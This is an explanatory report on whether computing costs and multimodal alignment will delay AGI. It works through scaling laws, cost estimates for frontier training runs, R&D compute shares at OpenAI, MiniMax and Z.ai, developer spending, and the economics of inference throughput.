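# Compute Costs and Multimodal Alignment as Limits on Near-Term Artificial General Intelligence

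## Why might computing costs and multimodal alignment delay AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Some forecasters expect it within a few years, others in the second half of the century. Those who expect a longer wait often cite two technical limits. One is the cost of computing power, meaning the chips, electricity and data centres that developers need to build and run large AI models. The other is the difficulty of making a single model understand images, sound and video as well as it understands text, a problem researchers call multimodal alignment.

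### Models, tokens and computing power

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how each part of the input affects the output. Software first splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The parameters normally stay fixed after training. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference.

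Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training compute, the total FLOP used in a training run, is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, as the research organisation Epoch AI explained in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). When developers divide a compute budget well, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows a model about ten times larger, trained on about ten times as much text. Inference takes far less compute per request, but the operator pays for it with every request.

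More compute produces more capable models partly because a larger model can store more patterns, and more text contains more patterns to find. Researchers have also measured scaling laws, curves along which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. Epoch AI adds a historical argument from the computer scientist Richard Sutton that researchers repeatedly looked for the right theory of intelligence, then found that simple methods worked once computing became cheap enough. Better algorithms matter about as much as hardware, though Epoch AI tentatively suggests that compute may drive these too, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of it. These patterns are not guaranteed to hold, and scaling laws predict only error on text, which is much less regularly related to competence at a job.

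*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) breaks recent growth in effective compute, meaning physical compute adjusted for better algorithms, into three yearly factors. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply to 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase. Each factor is uncertain, and their errors also multiply in the total.

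### Modalities and what it means to align them

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or video. A language model can process a picture if software cuts it into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, which the model treats like any other token. But the vectors for a photograph of a dog may have no useful relation to the vector for the word "dog". Multimodal alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values, creates that relation. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey of the field, defines alignment as mapping different modalities into compatible representation spaces, so that a system can associate related information across them. A well-aligned model would give the same answer whether it received a table of figures as typed text, a photograph or speech.

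Processing images also takes computing power, which links the two limits. Most large models use attention, a step that compares every token with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives this computation as proportional to (n_v + n_t)² × d, where n_v is the number of visual tokens, n_t the number of text tokens and d the length of each vector. Adding a 900-token image to a 100-token question therefore increases the number of tokens tenfold and the attention computation a hundredfold, though total computation rises less because attention is only part of it. Engineers can drop some visual tokens or skip some comparisons, but these shortcuts reduce the flow of information between image and text. *From Models to Systems* (2026), a survey of efficient multimodal learning, identifies computational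 inefficiency as the field's main bottleneck, one that often rules out use in real time or on small devices.

### What would count as AGI

No forecast date means anything without a definition of the thing forecast, and definitions are plentiful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades ago. Three current ones matter most here:

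- Genewein and colleagues mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, and a RAND team, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly require human-level performance on most such work.
- Spiegel (2025), in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, requires a system that can also solve physical problems, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.

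Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further and propose a scored test.

The choice of definition can move a forecast for AGI by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Changing the wording of the question shifted estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same.

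### The argument for delay

The case that the two limits put AGI out of near reach has four premises:

1. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially more compute.
2. Compute is costly, and its supply is limited.
3. General intelligence needs more than text.
4. Current models join the modalities poorly.

Therefore AGI is not near.

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes both halves of this argument and puts the chance of AGI before 2033 below one in a thousand. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. It also argues that an AGI must be able to see, that models cannot learn from video the way they learn from text, and that a shortage of compute is not the reason.

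Another question in the post was why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. That part of the argument is now out of date. As of December 2026, the leading models accept images as well as text and work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. Genewein and colleagues list some results of 2026, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. In an April 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection *The future of AI*, Denain and Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. But in a July study from the same collection, Ou and Burnham had frontier models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, and the models did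 not improve with practice and scored far below expert humans.

The conclusion therefore has to rest on the four premises, which are not equally strong. The claim about exponential compute has a good deal of support. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that linear progress needs exponential resources in every field, and that AI kept progressing for years only because exponential improvements in chips offset the rising cost. But exponential need is not a obstacle while supply also grows exponentially, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. The argument therefore depends on how soon that growth ends. Dettmers, who believes chips have stopped improving in any way that matters, wrote in December 2025 that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years", which means until the end of 2027 at the latest. Dan Fu of the cloud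 company Together AI replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers badly underuse their chips, and that designing software and hardware together will unlock the next tenfold gain in performance.

Whether general intelligence needs more than text depends largely on the definition. Under Spiegel's definition, it plainly does. The answer is less clear if general intelligence is defined by economic value. Epoch AI points out that people can do nearly 40% of jobs in the United States entirely remotely, so a system without a body could potentially do a large share of the economy's work. But remote workers still look at charts, screens and colleagues' faces, so it is easier to accept a system as general if it lacks hands than if it cannot see.

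The remaining premise concerns joining the modalities. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) describes models that reason over text, images, audio and video together as "sorely lacking". That could change within three years, so the argument also has to claim that more compute, the usual remedy, will not help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that "scaling merely replicates these failures at higher fidelity", but part of its support is weak. It models the noise in a set of image–caption pairs as 1 − (1 − p)^|D|, where p is the chance that a given pair does not match and |D| is the number of pairs. If one pair in a thousand is wrong, ten thousand pairs already give a value above 0.9999. But this is only the probability that the set contains at least one bad pair, as any large dataset will, and it does not measure how much harm those pairs do.

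Spiegel offers a better reason for doubt, based on method. Developers commonly train a separate module for each modality and then join the modules in a shared vector space. Yet one picture fits many captions, from "a dog" to "my neighbour's spaniel after its bath", and one instruction fits many sequences of movements, so a training rule that pulls each matched pair towards a single point misrepresents the relation. Newer designs relax that rule, but Spiegel replies that they still rely on separate decoders to fill in the details of each modality, so a concept's meaning can differ between modalities. If this is right, the problem requires a new design, and nobody can predict from a growth curve when that will arrive. The Effective Altruism Forum post acknowledges this uncertainty in a footnote on learning from video: "we have no idea when it will be solved". Such uncertainty is a reason to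 spread a forecast over many years, but it cannot by itself justify odds of a thousand to one against AGI in the next seven.

### Stopping progress, slowing it, or making it expensive

A constraint affects a forecast differently depending on whether it stops progress, slows it, or only makes the results expensive to use. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute behind the best model of December 2026. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AGI would arrive in December 2029.

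If growth in effective compute stops permanently after a hundredfold gain, the forecast has no date for AGI unless someone finds a method that needs less compute. If only spending stops growing, while chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year. The thousandfold gain then takes about 4.6 years, which moves the date to the middle of 2031. If growth continues at the full rate, AGI appears in December 2029, but it might charge $1 billion for work that human staff would do for $250,000. If the cost of running it falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, it matches the human price six years later, in December 2035. This price gap should not change a forecast of when the capability first exists, but it adds up to six years to a forecast of when machines will do most economically valuable work.

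Slower growth in compute can also delay AGI when the software is ready but the hardware is not. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures this with physical headroom, which is the compute that exists on the date when software alone would have reached AGI, divided by the compute that AGI requires. If headroom is one or more, there is no delay. If it is below one, AGI is delayed until enough hardware is built. With a headroom of one half and the paper's illustrative growth rate of 0.25 a year (about 28%), the delay is ln 2 ÷ 0.25, or 2.8 years, if the requirement does not change. If effective compute instead grew 4.5 times a year, the same shortage would last less than six months. The length of the delay depends at least as much on how fast capacity grows after the shortage begins as on how large the shortage is.

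Arguments for delay often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for another. Exponentially rising cost is a reason to expect slower progress, yet Dettmers concludes from it that AGI will not happen at all. He bases this stronger conclusion on three engineering judgements that can be tested by measurement: that chips will yield no further gains, that the transformer (the design behind nearly all large models) is close to physically optimal, and that improvements at the level of whole server racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

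## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

Dettmers's forecast of an early end to scaling is largely a claim about cost, which outsiders can estimate fairly well. The cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, depends on how many operations the training takes, how fast the chips perform them and the price of an hour of chip time.

### From parameters to dollars

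A rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the computer processes a token, it multiplies each active parameter by an input value and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. The rule ignores the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which add little computation unless the passages are very long.

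Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters, known as the active parameters. In the LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active for any one token. The rest take up memory but add almost nothing to training compute.

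Take a model with 300 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

1. The training compute is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run therefore takes 1.35 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 37.5 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill is $75 million.

With 20,000 chips, the run would last 78 days. The compute is close to the 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a leading model of late 2023.

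The least certain number here is the useful speed. An H100 can in theory perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, but chips are often idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, so the example assumes that 40% of this speed is usable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies the same formula to Chinese developers, who train on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. It assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the example run costs from $65 million to about $300 million. The paper assumes even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because much of that phase is spent generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently than training does.

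### Why each improvement needs a multiple of compute

For pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, the simplest scaling law is:

L = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the average prediction error, C is training compute, and E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the constants k and α by training many smaller models and fitting a curve. The second term is the avoidable error. To shrink it to a fraction r of its present size, a developer must multiply compute by r^(−1/α), regardless of how much compute they already use.

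If α is 0.15, close to the value implied by DeepMind's 2022 experiments for its Chinchilla model, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a hundred times the compute. Starting from the $75 million run, the first doubling adds $75 million to the cost. At unchanged prices, the tenth adds $38.4 billion and removes about 10% of a much smaller remaining error. The premise that steady progress needs exponentially more compute rests on this arithmetic, which holds only for a fixed training method, because a better algorithm reduces the error at every level of compute.

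A developer must also decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. The fuller version of the law has a separate term for each:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so the error from too little data remains and soon dominates. Similarly, training a small model on more text doesn't remove the error caused by its size. Because the two exponents, a and b, are similar, the best number of tokens per parameter stays roughly constant as compute grows. If that number is ρ, the formula for training compute gives a best model size of N = √(C ÷ 6ρ).

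Estimates of ρ have risen over time. Chinchilla's was about 20. Nesov takes a value of 40 from Meta's report on its 2024 model, Llama 3, then triples it to 120 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses one in eight of its parameters, and doubles that to 240 for one that uses one in thirty. With ρ at 120, the best use of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP is a model with 274 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is close to the worked example. In practice, developers often train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run for users.

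These ratios come from small experiments. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed to a newer fit, Farseer, in which the best number of tokens per parameter keeps rising with scale. Farseer's experiments used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest runs of 2026 probably used about 400,000 times as much. A wrong ratio would waste part of the budget but would not remove the need to multiply compute.

### What earlier training runs cost

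The most thorough historical study is *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It examined 41 models published between October 2015 and December 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

Their preferred method charges each training run for the value its hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. They started from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and assumed that this hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. For hardware worth $30,000 per chip, this comes to about $1.10 per chip per hour before electricity. As a check, they repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices. The growth rate was nearly the same (2.5 times a year)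 but the costs were about twice as high, so the rate is better established than the cost of any single model.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million, and that buying the necessary hardware would have cost $800 million. The smaller figure is the right one when the cost of the hardware is spread over its useful life, but a new competitor without chips or a rental contract faces the larger one.

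They also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4, by adding salaries and failed experiments. Pay for research staff, including company shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for only 2% to 6%. The supply of electricity may still limit how many chips a developer can run.

If the trend continued, they calculated, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

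### The largest runs of 2026

Leading developers seldom publish training compute, so most figures are outside estimates of uneven quality. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* grades these estimates by precision, and rates an estimate as high-precision if it is based on a known parameter count and amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but grades this as low-precision because it had only the company's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It calls its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 speculative.

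The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for four well-known models and Nesov's for the largest runs of 2026. The costs are calculated using the worked example's speed and price for every model, so they are not what the developers paid at the time.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $0.4 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million |
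| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | $290 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $690 million |
| Largest runs, inferred | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | $1.8 billion, or $0.9 billion in 8-bit arithmetic |

In its summary of findings as of September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

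The 2026 figure is an inference from electricity supply. Nesov starts from an estimate that each leading AI company had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and assumes each used 300 megawatts for its largest pretraining run. That would power about 200,000 H100s. Running for three months at 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on these chips. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably reached this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly did. *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong page, estimates about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud, but it uses the same calculation, so it adds no independent support.

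The 300-megawatt figure is the weakest step in the estimate. A company that gave its largest run half as much power would have done half as much training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, Epoch AI analyst Josh You was more cautious and expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If Nesov is right, the largest runs now cost nearly $1 billion at rental prices, and perhaps half that for a company that owns its chips. That would put costs somewhat below the path Cottier and colleagues projected.

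### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Before a developer starts the final run, its researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. A large run is too expensive to repeat, so they want to settle the method first. R&D compute is the computing used for this earlier work and the final run.

Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to the final runs of released models at three companies:

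| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's published models, converted it into dollars with the formula above, and compared the result with spending one quarter earlier, since developers pay for the research some months before a release. They ran the conversion 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and missing FLOP counts. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, not from a company filing.

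The MiniMax share is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a carefully planned final run, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher.

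Even so, the gap between a training run and a research programme is much wider than earlier work assumed. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the final run at least a quarter of the total. Part of the difference arises because company-wide R&D compute also covers basic research and models that are never released, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for those too. At OpenAI's 2024 share, a $75 million run would be part of a research budget of about $780 million.

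One consequence for the argument that cost will delay AGI is that the largest training run could keep growing for a while after total budgets stop growing. A developer that raised the final run's share of its compute from 10% to 40% could quadruple the run without buying more chips. But at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a fourfold increase is less than a year's growth, and it would take compute away from the experiments that produce better algorithms.

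Companies behind the frontier may be able to skip much of the exploration by reading published research, imitating successful models or training on their output. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. If catching up is that cheap, high costs would affect who reaches AGI first more than they would limit how many companies eventually have it.

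### What developers spend now

Total spending now far exceeds the cost of any single training run. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing about threefold from a higher starting level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

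Anthropic's figure is unusually reliable because the company is preparing to sell shares and has to publish its accounts. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) that the company spent that amount in the first half of the year, less than in the third quarter alone. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion went to short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. A developer that needs chips immediately may therefore pay well above the $2 an hour assumed in the worked example.

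These sums cover inference as well as training, so it is hard to infer the cost of a new model from them alone. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, or roughly 60% and 40% of the total. If that split still held and final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, they would account for about $600 million of the quarter's $10 billion. The true amount could easily be lower. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was nearly four times its estimated revenue for all of 2025, and serving that many more requests has probably raised inference's share.

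Whether a developer can afford frontier training also depends on its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Revenue therefore covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, including research. That weakens the claim that frontier training is already unaffordable, although the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The quarter's results don't show whether revenue and chip supply can keep up.

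### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4 and disappointed many users. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, and this looked to many observers like the end of scaling.

One cause was a shortage of chips. In comments to Transformer, You said that a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months, when OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

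The other cause was that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* attributes the drop to a focus on post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. For a time, extra compute improved models far more in post-training than in pretraining, though the returns to reinforcement learning are also limited. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

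Pretraining was still improving models when GPT-4.5 was released. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta had released these models within eight months, too short a time for the training methods to change much. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. Its users were disappointed because the predicted gain was modest for the price, and because smaller models with better post-training had become serious rivals.

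The size of the final training run is a poor measure of progress when training methods differ. Grok 4 had the largest known run, using more than three times the compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, yet Transformer reported that evaluators had not found it markedly better than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI had bought more compute instead of improving its algorithms as its competitors had.

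Final-run compute also leaves out the research behind a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise by about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who tracked only the largest final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back on compute in 2025.

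## What does it cost to run a model for its users?

The cost of inference grows with use. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *What is the AI compute crunch*, AI policy expert Lennart Heim estimated that if ten times as many people used AI ten times as heavily, providers would need close to a hundred times the compute. The cost of each answer depends on how many users a set of chips can serve at once. That number depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic and how fast they fetch data from memory.

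### Prefill and decoding

A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill it processes all the input tokens in parallel. For each token it computes a key and a value, vectors that the attention step uses to process later tokens, and stores them in memory as the KV cache. During decoding the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

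A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can multiply by it. In prefill, the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. In decoding, it fetches the parameters again for every output token, and with a single user it applies them to only that token. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an August 2026 article by the venture capital firm Wing VC, decoding for a few users performs one or two operations per byte fetched, on chips designed for two or three hundred. When decoding for so few users, the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

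Providers reduce the waste by batching, which means producing the next token for many users in the same step. The chips then fetch the parameters once for the whole batch. They still fetch each user's KV cache separately, since every user has a different conversation.

### How many users can share a rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. It runs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips, which can together perform 7.2 × 10^17 operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic and fetch 576 terabytes a second from memory. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The batch size, B, is the number of users the rack serves at once.

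Prefill takes two operations per active parameter for each token. With 32 billion active parameters and 8,000 tokens, that is 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 5.1 × 10^14 operations per user, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds (ms). Attention brings the total to about 1 ms per user, or about B ms for a batch of B users. Fetching the parameters takes little time by comparison. They occupy 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, which the rack can read in 0.9 ms for the whole batch.

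Decoding instead spends more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. The rack has to read those 500 gigabytes once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms however many users share the batch. At each step it also reads every user's KV cache, about 280 megabytes each, which adds about 0.5 ms per user over the whole answer. For a batch of B users, decoding therefore takes about 868 + 0.5 × B ms, while its arithmetic needs only about 0.5 × B ms.

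Kimi's designers compressed the cache into one short vector per token. This multiplies the attention arithmetic in decoding by three to four, but the processors have spare capacity at that stage.

Providers also use that spare time to process the next batch's input while the current batch is decoding, a technique called chunked prefill. If the overlap is perfect, the time to serve a batch is the larger of two totals:

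- arithmetic: 1 × B + 0.5 × B = 1.5 × B ms
- data transfer: 869 + 0.5 × B ms

The totals are equal when B is 869. The table applies these formulas to four batch sizes. It starts at 100 users because the formula overstates the fetching time for smaller batches, which don't use all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.

| Users at once | Arithmetic | Data transfer | Output tokens a second, whole rack | Output tokens a second, each user |
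|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 2,610 ms | 1,739 ms | 667,000 | 380 |

Up to about 870 users, each additional user shares a parameter fetch that the rack has to make anyway, so total output rises. Beyond that point the processors have no spare time, so doubling the batch to 1,740 users halves each user's speed and leaves total output unchanged. The crossover is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI gives the time for decoding arithmetic as 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 ms in another. With the lower value, total output would stop rising at about 1,090 users.

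Longer inputs sharply lower the crossover, to about 130 users at 25,000 input tokens per user. Each user now sends about three times as many tokens, and the attention step compares each token with about three times as many others, so attention in prefill takes about ten times the arithmetic. The KV cache only triples in size, and the time to fetch the parameters stays the same. A crossover of 130 implies that each user adds nearly 7 ms more arithmetic than data transfer, compared with 1 ms before, so far fewer users fill the processors' spare time.

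Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one step. Each correct prediction saves a full fetch of the main model's parameters. At a fixed batch size, good implementations make decoding about three times faster, but prefill doesn't benefit, so total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. The technique helps only while memory is the limit. Checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic per fetch, so the rack reaches the crossover where arithmetic becomes the limit with fewer users.

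### From one rack to the world's chips

No real rack achieves these speeds. Epoch AI corrected for this using 111 test runs from InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs were of Kimi K2.5, a model that appears to have the same core architecture. In the best fit to the runs, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 ms at each step. These values lowered the estimate for one rack from a little over 600,000 output tokens a second to about 400,000.

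That figure is an extrapolation, because the test runs with the highest throughput used systems much smaller than a full rack. The crossover of 870 users also assumes the idealised rack. In practice, memory falls further short of its rated speed than arithmetic does, so a real rack without speculative decoding needs a larger batch before arithmetic becomes the limit.

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold enough GB200 chips for about 27,000 such racks, which would produce about 11 billion tokens a second. Adding 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, also from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, brings the total to roughly 20 billion a second. The next table shows how quickly that total shrinks as inputs get longer. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch AI's totals. One gives the number of copies of the model that could run at once, each writing 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users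 accept. The other gives the cost of the chips, assuming 8-bit arithmetic costs the same as in the earlier training example. A GB200 rack does as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 180 H100s, so at $2 per H100-hour it costs about $360 an hour.

| Tokens in and out | Output tokens a second, all Blackwell chips | Copies running at once | Chip cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | $0.25 |
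| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | $0.80 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | $10 |

For forecasting AGI, the most important figure is the number of copies that could run at once. If a model the size of Kimi K2.6 were an AGI, the chips of late 2025 could run at least 14 million copies of it continuously. If throughput fell in proportion to model size, they could still run millions of copies of a system ten times as large at the longest input length. A shortage of inference chips would therefore limit how much work AGI could take over at first, but would be very unlikely to prevent AGI from existing.

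The costs in the table are closer to a minimum than to what providers pay. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 at the middle input length. That is $12 per million including input, or about fifteen times the chip cost above. Epoch AI also guesses that Moonshot charges little more than its own costs. If both are right, most of the gap must come from things the chip cost leaves out, such as staff, less efficient chips, half-empty batches and idle hours at night. Ordinary traffic, unlike a benchmark, doesn't keep chips busy all the time.

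Epoch AI's world totals count only Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Counting every chip would raise the totals by a factor of up to 2.5. But Epoch AI also assumes that all Blackwell chips serve users. If every company split its compute as Anthropic seems to have done in 2025, only about 40% of the chips would be available for inference, and the two corrections would roughly cancel out.

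### Supply and demand

Epoch AI estimates that world inference capacity for a fixed model and input length is growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Total memory bandwidth is growing faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year, but in the long run the slower growth of arithmetic capacity limits how fast inference can grow. Demand is harder to measure, and the best available proxies are counts of the tokens that providers process. These have been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and in the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers.

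Token volumes look less alarming than their growth rates. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. At eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million of those would be output. Exponential View's worldwide figure is about 5 billion a second. Even if all of those were output tokens, the Blackwell chips could produce them by running a model of Kimi's size at short and medium input lengths.

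Programming could use up this spare capacity, because coding agents work with long inputs and some companies already use them heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for the 25 million Kimi tokens mentioned above. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If the same share of all engineers used AI as heavily as Meta's employees or those Apple engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper end is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply at the longest input length.

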